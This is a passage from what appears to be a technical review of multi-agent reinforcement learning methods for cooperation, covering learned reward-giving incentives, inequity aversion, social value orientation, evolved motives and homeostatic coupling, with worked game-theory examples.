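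In the two-agent version of Cleanup, one LIO agent learned to clean while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Over five runs on each of two maps, LIO agents scored far higher than ordinary learners and approached the score of a single controller trained on their joint reward. The ordinary learners also cleaned, but then competed for the apples.

LIO also beat inequity-averse agents, which competed in much the same way. Their penalty had a weight of 0.05 for earning more than the other agent and 0 for earning less. Yang and colleagues tuned these agents' learning rates and exploration but report only one setting of the penalty, so a stronger built-in penalty might have matched LIO.

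Yang and colleagues tested the reward-giving agent at intervals with scripted partners. For much of training, it gave more to a partner that removed waste than to one that fired the cleaning beam and missed. After 40,000 episodes, it rewarded misses as well. The partner it trained with had stopped missing by then, so training no longer provided examples of the difference.

### What later methods changed

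The idea of a payer that anticipates learning is older than LIO. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) had an outside planner predict players' next updates in small matrix games and use those predictions to hand out rewards and punishments. Cooperation lasted in some games after they switched the planner off, but in others it needed continued payments, which shrank over time.

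*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applied LIO's calculation to such a planner. Its method, MetaGrad, sets incentives for everybody and tries to maximize the group's total reward minus the incentives it gives, so the other agents can be ordinary learners. In Escape Room, MetaGrad reached the best possible values with five agents (about 26) and ten agents (about 40). A planner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in only one of eight runs, using the random seed on which the researchers had tuned it.

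They also used MetaGrad to set income taxes in a simulated economy, where it achieved a better combination of productivity and equality than either the ordinary planner or US federal tax rates. The ordinary planner did less badly there than in Escape Room. Agents in the economy earn something under any tax, so the planner always gets some feedback, whereas in Escape Room a payment that is slightly too small changes nothing.

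In *LOPT* (2023), a central planner learns to tax or subsidize each agent according to its effect on the others. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) ranks recorded episodes by how well the group withstood and recovered from disruptions, then infers a reward function that favors the better ones. Adding this reward to the agents' individual rewards made their shared resource collapse less often. No agent gives reward to another, so the method is closer to a built-in motive that the designer learns from data.

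With more than two agents, each can leave it to the others to provide incentives. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, found that cooperation under learned incentives repeatedly rose and collapsed for this reason. They analyzed a simple game in which cooperators can give up some of their own reward to punish defectors. A cooperator that punishes always earns less than one that doesn't, so the agents learn to stop punishing and defection returns.

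Their remedy is an extra training term that pushes agents with similar behavior to give similar incentives. It made cooperation stable in Cleanup and Harvest, while LIO succeeded in Cleanup with three agents but did worse with more. The designer builds in this motive, so the agents don't arrive at stable incentives through self-interest alone. Dong and colleagues also tried including received gifts in the objective for the part of the agent that gives incentives. The agents then rewarded one another regardless of what they did, which supports leaving received gifts out of *J*, as LIO does.

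In *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), each agent learns what share of its reward to give away, with the aim of raising the group's average reward. Kong and colleagues also have agents give away a share of their own reward, so the group's total stays the same. The share depends on how much better the other agent's action was for the giver than the giver expected, divided by the gap between the best and worst possible actions.

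Suppose there are two agents, a giver and a partner, and the partner's helpful action is worth 8 to the giver and its unhelpful action 2. If the giver thought both actions equally likely, it expected 5, so when the partner helps, it passes on (8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = 50% of its reward. If it was 90% sure the partner would help, it expected 7.4 and passes on 10%. By this formula, the partner receives a smaller share as its help becomes more predictable.

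In practice, the gifts continued. In a four-agent Cleanup run, one agent did all the cleaning, earned nothing from the environment and received the most gifts. Kong and colleagues' method beat LIO in all four grid games they tested. They say LIO is hard to move from one game to another because the scale of its gifts has to be set by hand.

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) replaces gifts with fines. Each agent first trains a network to recognize which actions by others harm it most. It then fines those actions, which also reduces its own total reward, and fines less often if defection doesn't fall. In a five-player game where contributing 1 returns only 0.6 to the contributor, contributing loses 0.4, so the fine from each of the four others must exceed 0.4 ÷ 4 = 0.1 to make it worthwhile. In training, fines of 0.3 or more always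 produced full cooperation.

The network accounts for most of the method's success. Removing it ruined the results in all four grid games, while removing the rule for cutting back on fines changed the group's extrinsic reward by less than 0.2%. But the agents in these tests were all playing copies of themselves, and the rule is meant for partners that don't respond to fines.

**Reputation.** In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), neighbors learn to assess an agent, and their average assessment takes the place of a gift in its reward. Like LIO, *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) differentiates through other agents, but it doesn't use gifts. Agents decide whether to help one another based on reputation, and each learner traces how its actions will affect its later rewards through the rules others use to judge it. According to the paper,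 agents that learn from sampled rewards alone tend to miss these delayed effects and end up acting the same way in every situation.

Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, predict where the recipients' learning will end instead of predicting their next update. A leader chooses payments to several followers to maximize its own reward minus the cost of paying, assuming each follower does as well as it can given those payments. They prove that the procedure converges to a stationary point, where no small change improves the result, though a better solution may exist.

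This avoids LIO's problem of weighing a gift against the benefit from a single episode, but it requires two strong assumptions. The first is that a follower with several equally good options picks the one that suits the leader. Under this assumption, a gift of exactly 1 would be enough to produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although a real learner would have no reason to prefer cooperating. The second is that the followers don't affect one another's situations or rewards, which rules out games like Harvest and Cleanup.

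## Building concern for others into the reward

Agents with a fixed prosocial motive don't have to learn which others to give reward to or how much to give. Researchers have mostly built one of three terms into the agent's reward: a share of the others' reward, a penalty for differences between agents' rewards, or a target for how the agents divide the reward.

### A weight on the other agent's reward

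In the opening example, the agent with built-in concern received its own payoff plus *w* times the other player's. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, use a version in which the two weights add up to 1:

reward = (1 − *q*) × own reward + *q* × partner's reward

The agent is selfish at *q* = 0, weighs both rewards equally at *q* = 0.5 and ignores its own at *q* = 1. For *q* below 1, the two versions differ only in scale when *w* = *q*/(1 − *q*), so the Prisoner's Dilemma threshold of *w* = 1/2 becomes *q* = 1/3.

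Peysakhovich and Lerer applied this motive to Stag Hunt and proved that raising *q* for either player enlarges the basin of attraction of the outcome in which both hunt. The medium-risk game from the section on gifting, where hunting alone earns −6, illustrates why. A selfish agent hunts only if it expects its partner to hunt with probability above 7/8. An agent with *q* = 0.5 gets 2 if both hunt, 1 if both forage, and (−6 + 1)/2 = −2.5 if only one hunts, whichever one it is. Foraging is therefore risky for this agent too, because its partner may hunt alone. If the partner hunts with probability *p*, hunting earns 2*p* − 2.5(1 − *p*) and foraging earns −2.5*p* + (1 − *p*), so hunting is better when *p* is above 7/16.

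Peysakhovich and Lerer also proved that learning ends with both players hunting if even one player's *q* is high enough, but in this game that player's *q* must be 1. A forager earns 1 whatever its partner does, so hunting next to one helps nobody, and an agent that is sure its partner will forage should forage too. At *q* = 0.5, concern for the partner improves the odds of a good outcome but doesn't guarantee it. They mostly avoid values above 0.5, because an agent with a higher *q* might give up its own reward for an outcome that lowers the total.

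In pairs of agents trained on the matrix game, one prosocial agent with *q* = 0.5 did almost as much good as two. In groups of five, making one agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that everybody would hunt if the other four played only with that agent, but had little effect if all five played with one another. In a "weak-link" game, where each of five agents chose an effort from 0 to 5 and the lowest effort determined how well the project went, the group coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial.

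The same was true of games on a 5 by 5 grid. In one, an agent could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured, when picking it gave both agents 2 points. One prosocial agent helped because its partner easily learned to wait too. In another, the agents earned 5 points each by reaching a stag together, but an agent that reached it alone lost points. One prosocial agent made little difference in this game because the stag moved toward the nearest agent. Early in training, that agent usually met the stag alone and learned to avoid it.

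Concern for a partner's reward can let a selfish partner exploit the agent. Peysakhovich and Lerer also expect it to slow learning when the agent has little influence on its partner, because the partner's reward then mostly adds noise.

### Inequity aversion

Hughes and colleagues adapted their motive from a model of human fairness by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. With *N* agents, agent *i* receives

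*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *a*/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − *b*/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0)

where *r*ᵢ is its own extrinsic reward and the sums run over the other agents *j*. The first penalty counts how far the others are ahead of it, and the second how far it is ahead of them. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt, so *a* is the weight on envy and *b* the weight on guilt.

In the opening Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players' payoffs differ by 3 when only one of them cooperates and are equal otherwise. An inequity-averse player therefore receives these rewards:

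| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1 | −3 − 3*a* |
| **Defect** | −3*b* | −2 |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating is better when −1 > −3*b*, or *b* > 1/3. Enough guilt therefore removes greed, the temptation to defect against a cooperator. If the other player defects, cooperating gives −3 − 3*a*, which is below −2 for every *a* ≥ 0. Guilt has no effect here because the cooperator is behind, and envy makes cooperating even worse. So fear of the other's defection remains at every setting, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

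Guilt above 1/3 in effect turns the game into a Stag Hunt. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is better when *p* is above (1 + 3*a*)/(3*a* + 3*b*), where *a* is envy and *b* is guilt. With *b* = 1/2 and no envy, this threshold is 2/3. Adding envy of 1/2 raises it to 5/6. A weight *w* on the other player's payoff works differently, since *w* above 1/2 removes greed and fear together.

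In a grid game, agents eat apples at different moments, so applying the formula directly would always make the latest eater look better off than the others. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed reward traces. At each step, an agent's trace is a fixed fraction of its previous value plus any new reward, so it measures how much the agent has earned recently. Every agent can see all the traces.

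The best weights they found were 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt. The guilt weight is far below the threshold of 1/3, but the penalty applies again at every step until the trace fades. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, for example, uses traces that keep 97.5% of their value from step to step, so the effect of one apple on the trace adds up to 1 + 0.975 + 0.975² + … = 40. An agent that stays ahead of all the others would then lose about 0.05 × 40 = 2 to guilt for an apple worth 1.

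### Guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents on both games. Agents could fine one another with a beam that reduced the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. Selfish agents failed to cooperate in either game.

Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently removed large amounts of waste, and the group collected many more apples. An agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its penalty by cleaning, because this produces apples for the others. But this required most of the group to be guilty. An agent is penalized only for earning more than others, so the penalty for defecting is small when few others cooperate. For the same reason, a guilty player in the small game cooperates only if its partner is likely to.

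Envy didn't help in Cleanup, because fining an agent for eating apples doesn't make cleaning more attractive to it. In Harvest, where cooperation only requires agents to hold back, envy helped more than guilt. Five guilty agents did slightly better than selfish ones, while a single envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable.

The envious agent achieved this by fining agents that took too much. With a weight of 5 and four other agents, it loses 5/4 = 1.25 reward per step for each apple its trace is behind another agent's. Firing the beam reduces its reward by 1, which puts it slightly further behind the rest, but a hit takes 50 from the target and wipes out any ordinary lead. The other agents learn that they get fined for overeating.

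Hughes and colleagues report that the fines from this kind of policing took so much of the group's reward that the total rose much less than the number of apples eaten. Mohamed and colleagues later gave inequity aversion to all seven agents in their version of Harvest. The agents either nearly stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's average total was −1,935, compared with 211 for selfish agents. The results varied enormously between runs, but they suggest that one envious agent can help a group more than seven can.

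### An early signal of later harm

In Harvest, an agent is rewarded immediately for overeating, but the loss of regrowth comes much later, and reinforcement learning has trouble connecting the two. Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion gives agents an earlier signal. An agent that takes too much gets ahead of the others, so while it is still overeating, either its own aversion to being ahead ("guilt") lowers its reward or a neighbor with an aversion to being behind ("envy") fines it. The agent can learn from this immediate penalty without having to trace the later shortage back to its own actions.

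They tested the idea by delaying the penalties. Delayed guilt no longer helped in Cleanup, and delayed envy no longer led to effective policing in Harvest. This shows that timing matters, but any penalty is harder to learn from when it comes long after the action. The test doesn't show that a gap in reward is a reliable sign of harm.

If all five agents strip the field at the same rate, none is ahead of the others, so guilt penalizes none of them. This may be part of the reason guilt had so little effect in Harvest, although Hughes and colleagues give a different one, that the guilt signal there depends too much on the changing arrangement of apples.

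Mohamed and colleagues found another weakness in Cleanup. An agent that has just eaten looks far better off than one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. When the guilt penalty was strong, agents avoided it by not eating at all, so the researchers had to use a weak one. To fix this, they added a forecast of each agent's future reward to its trace. The forecast doubled the total reward in Cleanup for agents that estimated one another's rewards, a method explained below.

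### A target for how agents divide the reward

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used a motive from social psychology called social value orientation. It describes the division of reward between an agent and the rest of its group as an angle:

angle = arctan(others' average reward ÷ own reward)

The angle is 0° if the agent earns everything, 45° if it earns the same as the others' average, and 90° if the others earn everything. An agent with a reward of 6 among others averaging 2 is at arctan(2/6), or about 18°. The designer gives each agent a target, and the agent learns from

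own reward − weight × |target angle − current angle|

using smoothed rewards for the angle. Only the ratio matters, so an agent with a target of 45° meets it equally well when everyone earns 1 and when everyone earns 100.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played Cleanup and HarvestPatch in randomly chosen groups of five. HarvestPatch is a version of Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches. All 30 agents had the same target in uniform populations, while the targets varied around an average in mixed populations. The table shows some of the final results, with equality measured from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all get the same).

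| Targets | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Agents with higher targets cleaned more and were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch. Populations of pure altruists, with targets of 90°, produced a lot of reward but divided it very unequally. Each agent was trained to favor reward for the others over reward for itself, so most of them worked to produce it and a few ended up collecting it.

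McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity solves this problem. The mixed populations averaging 75° did far better than the altruists in Cleanup and shared more equally in both games. But no uniform population had a target of 75°, so the improvement could come from the less extreme target rather than the mixture. At 45°, where there were both mixed and uniform populations, mixing the targets made little difference in Cleanup.

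### Agents that leave the work to others

The altruists' split is a variant of the lazy agent problem. When agents share their reward, each benefits from the others' work even if it does none. Once one agent has learned to clean, the rest have little reason to learn it too. A high group total can hide this imbalance. Mohamed and colleagues trained five agents that added the others' average reward to their own, and the group collected 1,530 in Cleanup, about six times as much as selfish agents did. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing.

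A division of labor isn't necessarily bad for the group, since somebody has to clean while somebody else eats. It does become a problem when one cleaner can't keep up. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, created this situation with a two-agent version of Cleanup in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. They combined concern for the other agent with a preference for equality:

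utility = [(1 − *q*) × ownᵏ + *q* × otherᵏ]^(1/*k*)

At *k* = 1, this is Peysakhovich and Lerer's weighted sum. Lower values of *k* favor equal outcomes. In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues used *q* = 0.7 and *k* = 0.2. Suppose an agent can either leave all 8 apples to its partner or split them evenly. Under the weighted sum, giving them all away scores 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 and the even split scores 4. With *k* = 0.2, giving them all away scores only 0.7⁵ × 8 ≈ 1.3, while the even split still scores 4.

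With the combined motive, both agents learned to clean in nine of ten training runs, compared with two runs with inequity aversion and none with shared reward, where agents learned from the pair's average reward. In all ten shared-reward runs, one agent cleaned and the other benefited without cleaning. The combined motive also produced the most reward, 0.31 per step compared with 0.18 for shared reward and 0.14 for inequity aversion. When the beam worked normally, both agents cleaned in six runs with the combined motive, three with inequity aversion and none with shared reward.

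The comparison with inequity aversion is not entirely fair, because Wei and colleagues applied the formula to each agent's future rewards, while the inequity-averse agents compared past ones. Tests with different settings give better evidence for the combination. Giving more weight to the other agent increased the amount of cleaning, and a stronger preference for equality spread the cleaning more evenly without changing the total. But at very high values of *q*, both the rewards and the work became much less equal.

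### Motives that evolve

In all these experiments, researchers chose the formula and searched for weights that worked. The reward networks in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* used every player's reward trace as input. The more successful networks spread through the population, with small random changes to their weights. A network had to be in use for 4 million steps before it was eligible for selection.

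The population of 50 agents played Cleanup and Harvest in groups of five. When each agent had its own reward network and selection favored agents with high extrinsic reward, the networks evolved to be selfish. The groups still earned about 0 in Cleanup and only moderately more than the selfish agents' 400 in Harvest. Evolutionary theory predicts this result, since a generous agent earns less than the agents it helps.

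The researchers then gave all five players in each episode the same reward network and selected that network by the group's total reward. They still selected each policy by its own agent's reward. These groups did as well as Hughes and colleagues' hand-tuned inequity-averse agents in both games. Giving each agent its own reward network also worked if cooperative agents played mainly with one another, but this required a reliable measure of how cooperative each agent was.

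The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, a simple network that rewarded an agent when others earned reward was enough. The Harvest networks had two large weights of opposite sign, which the researchers interpret as a check on others who take too much. This supports the earlier finding that guilt and envy suit different games.

An evolved motive is still close to a fixed one, because it changes so slowly that each policy learns under an almost constant reward. The designer also still influences it. The researchers chose to judge the networks by the group's total, and without that choice, cooperation didn't evolve among randomly matched players.

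### When agents cannot see one another's rewards

Most of these motives require each agent to know what rewards the others receive. That is easy to arrange in a simulation, but people's rewards aren't visible. Homeostatic coupling similarly requires the agent to have information about another's internal state.

Mohamed and colleagues have each agent use its own experience to judge how well the others are doing. The agent first learns to predict its own reward from its current observation, its action and its next observation. It then applies this predictor to the other agents' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place. Finally, it uses these estimates in an ordinary motive such as inequity aversion. The agents still need one another's observations and actions during training, so only their rewards can stay private.

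The table shows the average results in Cleanup with five agents, over eight runs.

| Motive | Group's total | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 248 | 5 |
| Others' average reward, true | 1,530 | 0 |
| Others' average reward, estimated | 1,512 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion, true | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion, estimated, with forecast | 1,353 | 252 |

Agents that added the others' average reward to their own did as well with estimated rewards as with true ones. The inequity-averse agents did better with estimates, but only because of the forecast; they earned about half as much without it. When they used the forecast, each agent took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning, so this combination also avoided the lazy agent problem. Another version left the agent's reward unchanged and used the estimates to adjust how strongly it learned from each action. Agents in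 this version earned 1,286, and the poorest agent's reward rose from 0 to 83.

The estimates worked less well in Harvest, where the best total was 416, compared with 744 for the best agents that saw true rewards. Ordinary selfish agents earned 211, but some of the gain over them may not come from concern for others, since agents whose own reward was merely rescaled earned 302.

The forecast also failed when each agent could see only a 15 by 15 window of the map. Inequity-averse agents stopped cooperating, even if they knew the true rewards, because they reacted to gaps that didn't exist. The version that adjusted learning from each action kept working.

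### Unequal agents

Inequity aversion treats a difference in reward as a sign that somebody has behaved selfishly. This makes sense only if agents that behave the same way earn the same reward. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem by subtracting 5 from all of one player's payoffs in the opening Prisoner's Dilemma. The better-off player's payoff comes first.

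| | Worse-off player cooperates | Worse-off player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Better-off player cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **Better-off player defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Subtracting 5 doesn't change either player's incentives, but it changes how inequity aversion affects them. The better-off player is ahead in every cell, so it feels only guilt. If the other cooperates, it gets −1 − 5*b* for cooperating and −8*b* for defecting. If the other defects, it gets −3 − 2*b* for cooperating and −2 − 5*b* for defecting. In both cases, it prefers to cooperate when *b* is above 1/3. The worse-off player is always behind and feels only envy, which raises its gain from defecting from 1 to 1 + 3*a*. When *b* is above 1/3, the players therefore end up in the upper right cell, where the better-off player cooperates and the worse-off player takes advantage by defecting.

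Demir and colleagues' main correction is to score each agent's payoff on its own scale, from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. Both players score 0.67 when they cooperate, so neither incurs a guilt or envy penalty. When one player defects against a cooperator, the defector scores 1 and the cooperator scores 0. The guilt penalty then removes the incentive to defect for both players, although *b* must now exceed 1 because the largest gap has shrunk to 1. In longer games, each agent's scale runs from the lowest to the highest value its trace has reached so far.

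They tested this in Harvest with ten agents, five of which earned 0.5 per apple and five 1.5. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners received such large penalties for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. With social value orientation, the low earners used their beams to knock the high earners out of the game temporarily, which narrowed the gap. The corrected motives removed both problems, and both types of agent cooperated. The corrected motives also led to faster cooperation in the Coin Game when the two agents' coins had different values.

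Those results come from three changes made together. Demir and colleagues rescaled the rewards, and they let each agent learn how others were doing only from the agents it could see, which passed on information about the rest. They also made concern for others stronger in agents whose actions affect others more. The designer has to choose how strong it should be for each type of agent.

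## Coupling one agent's internal state to another's

With the motives in the previous section, each agent's reward is given in advance. An apple, for example, is worth 1 to whoever eats it, however many that agent has already eaten. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the environment only changes the agent's body, and the agent computes its own reward from how much that change reduced its needs. A designer can then build in concern for another agent by adding the other agent's needs to the first agent's own.

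### Reward as the reduction of a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed this definition of reward as a theory of animal motivation. An animal's internal state consists of the quantities its body regulates, such as glucose level and temperature. Each has a set point, which is its ideal value. The drive, *D*, measures how far the state is from the set points, and the reward for an action is the drop in drive that follows it:

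reward = *D* before − *D* after

Suppose the only quantity is energy, its set point is 0, and the drive is the square of the energy level. A meal adds 0.1. Its reward depends on how hungry the agent is:

- at −0.5, the reward is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09
- at −0.1, it is 0.01 − 0 = 0.01
- at 0, it is 0 − 0.01 = −0.01

The same meal is worth nine times as much at −0.5 as at −0.1, and at the set point it is a punishment.

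Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximizes this reward also keeps its body as close to the set points as it can, provided that it discounts later rewards. We can see why by adding up the rewards. If each step's reward counts *γ* times as much as that of the step before, the total is

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + *γ*(*D*₁ − *D*₂) + *γ*²(*D*₂ − *D*₃) + … = *D*₀ − (1 − *γ*)(*D*₁ + *γD*₂ + *γ*²*D*₃ + …)

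The agent can't change *D*₀, its drive at the start, so it gets the highest total by keeping all the later drives low. Without discounting (*γ* = 1), the drives in between cancel out and only the first and last matter. An agent could then starve for most of its life without lowering its total, as long as it ate at the end.

### Feeding a partner

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, asked what would make such an agent feed another. Their simplest task is based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh with a neighbor that had none. One agent, the possessor, has food and chooses at every step whether to eat it or pass it to the other agent, the partner, which can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low. If it is high, it has a 0.1 probability of turning low at each step, and it then stays low until the agent gets food.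 The episode ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

The researchers compared four conditions, which differ in what the possessor can observe and what counts toward its drive.

| Condition | Possessor observes partner's energy | Partner's drive counts |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes |

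Where the partner's drive counts, the possessor's drive is

*D* = *D*(possessor) + 0.5 × *D*(partner)

Only the possessors in the last two conditions, whose internal states were coupled to their partners', learned to keep both agents alive. Possessors that only observed the partner's need, or had no information about it, rarely passed food.

The payoffs explain this result. Low energy adds about 2.94 to an agent's drive in this task. Suppose the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low. Passing food carries a 10% risk that the possessor's own energy will drop, which raises its drive by 0.1 × 2.94 = 0.29 on average. Passing does nothing to lower an uncoupled possessor's drive, so it should always eat, as Yoshida and Man point out, and it has no reason to use what it observes about the partner. For a coupled possessor, passing also lowers the drive by 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47, which is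 much more than the 0.29 increase.

Possessors that were coupled but couldn't see the partner's energy passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it. Those that were coupled and could see the partner's energy passed food more selectively, when that energy was low.

In the second task, the partner is stuck at one end of a row of five positions and the food is at the other end. The possessor has to fetch food and carry it across. In the third task, both agents move freely in a two-dimensional field and can find, eat and pass food. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move, and accidents occasionally drop an agent to that level. It then starves unless the other agent brings it food. In both tasks, only the coupled agents learned to help.

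In all three tasks, the episode ended when either agent died. When reward is a drop in drive, this rule doesn't give an uncoupled agent a reason to keep its partner alive. In the food-sharing task, a possessor that always eats has a constant drive, so it earns 0 at every step and loses nothing when the episode ends.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that agents with vulnerable bodies can come to care for others without a built-in coupling term, because their long-run survival depends on one another. In the two-dimensional task, Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents were vulnerable in this way but didn't learn to rescue each other. This was a weak test of the idea, because an agent had an accident only about once every 2,000 steps and the discount factor was 0.99, so a rescue 500 steps in the future counted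 for less than 1% of its value (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007).

### Inferring need from expressions

The simulator gave these agents direct access to the partner's energy. An earlier version of the study, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), relied only on this access. In 2025, the researchers added a way for the possessor to work out the partner's energy from the partner's outward expressions.

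Both agents have the same fixed neural network, which turns an agent's energy level into five numbers that everybody can see. These numbers stand in for something like a facial expression. The possessor observes both its own energy and its own expression, so it can train a second network, the decoder, to estimate energy from expression. It then applies the decoder to the partner's expression, squares the estimated energy to get the partner's drive, and adds half of that to its own drive. Mohamed and colleagues' agents similarly used their own experience to estimate one another's rewards.

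The table shows how many steps both agents survived in the five-position task, as an average over 20 runs with a 95% confidence interval.

| What the possessor had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's expression only | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Decoded energy only | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupling and partner's expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
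| Coupling and decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

Energy falls by 0.003 per step in this task, and an agent dies when its energy reaches −1. A partner that starts at its set point and never eats therefore dies after about 1 ÷ 0.003 = 333 steps. The uncoupled possessors' results are all close to this figure, which suggests that their partners got hardly any food.

When the decoder was trained, coupling made the pair survive at least six times as long. Letting the possessor also observe the partner may have helped further, but the confidence intervals overlap.

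Surprisingly, coupling helped even with an untrained decoder, whose output is an arbitrary function of the partner's expression. Yoshida and Man suspect this is related to energy being continuous here, since it didn't happen in the food-sharing task. Feeding the partner may by chance have lowered the estimated drive in some runs but not others, which would also explain why the results varied so much.

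The decoder works because both agents turn energy into expressions in the same way. It would misread a partner with a different body, and it cannot distinguish faked distress from real distress.

### A coupled agent that plans

In these experiments, the agents learned their policies, so it is hard to trace exactly how coupling changed a particular choice. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, built a coupled agent that doesn't learn. Its controller, which comes from *ReCoN-Ipsundrum* (Sanyal, 2026), simulates the possible actions and chooses the ones with the best predicted score:

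score = 2.0 × valence − 1.2 × arousal − 0.8 × salience − 0.4 × budget error

Valence measures how close the agent's energy is to its set point. Arousal rises when its energy differs from what it predicted, and salience is a lingering trace of what it has sensed. Without coupling, the budget error is the agent's own distress, which is how far its energy is below the set point. In the coupled agent, the budget error is its own distress plus *w* times its partner's, and this sum also feeds into valence and arousal.

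In a one-step version of the food-sharing task, the possessor starts with an energy of 0.55 and the partner with 0.20. An exact calculation showed that the possessor switches from eating to passing when *w* reaches about 0.91. Eating leaves the possessor at 0.79 and the partner at 0.19, while passing leaves them at 0.54 and 0.44.

In a second task, the agent starts in the middle of a corridor with food at one end and the partner at the other. Coupled agents fetched the food, carried it past a hazard and gave it to the partner at step 9 of 18. The partner's final energy was 0.27 instead of 0.02, while the helper's fell from 0.745 to 0.605. Agents that had access to the partner's state but were not coupled to it ate the food themselves.

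The coupled agents stopped helping in both tasks when Sanyal switched off the coupling or gave them an incorrect signal of their partner's energy. A sham change that left the coupling intact had no effect. Unlike in Yoshida and Man's tasks, the partner's death didn't end the episode, so the agents couldn't have been helping in order to prolong it.

The failure of observation alone is less informative here than in the learned agents, because with *w* at 0 the partner's state can't affect the score and so can't affect the choice. Sanyal acknowledges this and says that observation might support helping in richer systems. The tasks also involve no randomness, so the 64 repetitions of each condition gave identical results and amount to a single case.

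Coupling didn't always lead to helping. Sanyal tested weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 in the corridor under low, medium and high metabolic load. The load level changed how much energy agents used to live and move, and how much they gained from food. Agents helped at every weight from 0.25 up under low load, but no weight led to a rescue under medium or high load. Sanyal attributes this limit to energy demands and the time available. Because load changed several quantities at once, the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered most.

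Yoshida and Man's five-position task shows how such a limit can arise. Feeding the partner takes the possessor 10 steps: one to get the food, four to carry it, one to pass it and four to return. Feeding itself takes 2. Each meal adds 0.1 energy, which at 0.003 per step lasts about 33 steps, well over the 12 needed to feed both. But if the agents used more than 0.1 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.0083 energy per step, no schedule could sustain both, however much weight the possessor gave to the partner.

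### How coupling relates to a weight on the other's reward

When reward is a drop in drive, coupling turns out to be the simplest motive of the opening section in another form. Let *d*₁ be the agent's own drive and *d*₂ the partner's. The agent's reward is then

(*d*₁ + *wd*₂ before) − (*d*₁ + *wd*₂ after) = (drop in *d*₁) + *w* × (drop in *d*₂)

The first part is the agent's own reward, and the second is *w* times the partner's. Yoshida and Man's coupled agents therefore have a fixed prosocial motive with *w* = 0.5. If the payoffs in the opening Prisoner's Dilemma were drops in drive, these agents would be exactly at the threshold for cooperating.

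The difference lies in what the rewards measure. Suppose an agent with *w* = 0.5 has one piece of food. If food is always worth 1 to whoever eats it, the agent will never give it away, because it would lose 1 to gain 0.5. With squared drives, the answer depends on need. For an agent whose energy is *h* below its set point, a meal of 0.1 lowers the drive by *h*² − (*h* − 0.1)² = 0.2*h* − 0.01. Leaving out the time it takes to carry the food, passing is better than eating when

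0.5 × (0.2*h*₂ − 0.01) > 0.2*h*₁ − 0.01, or *h*₂ > 2*h*₁ − 0.05

An agent that is 0.2 below its set point will feed a partner that is more than 0.35 below its own. Help goes to the needier agent without a separate penalty for inequality.

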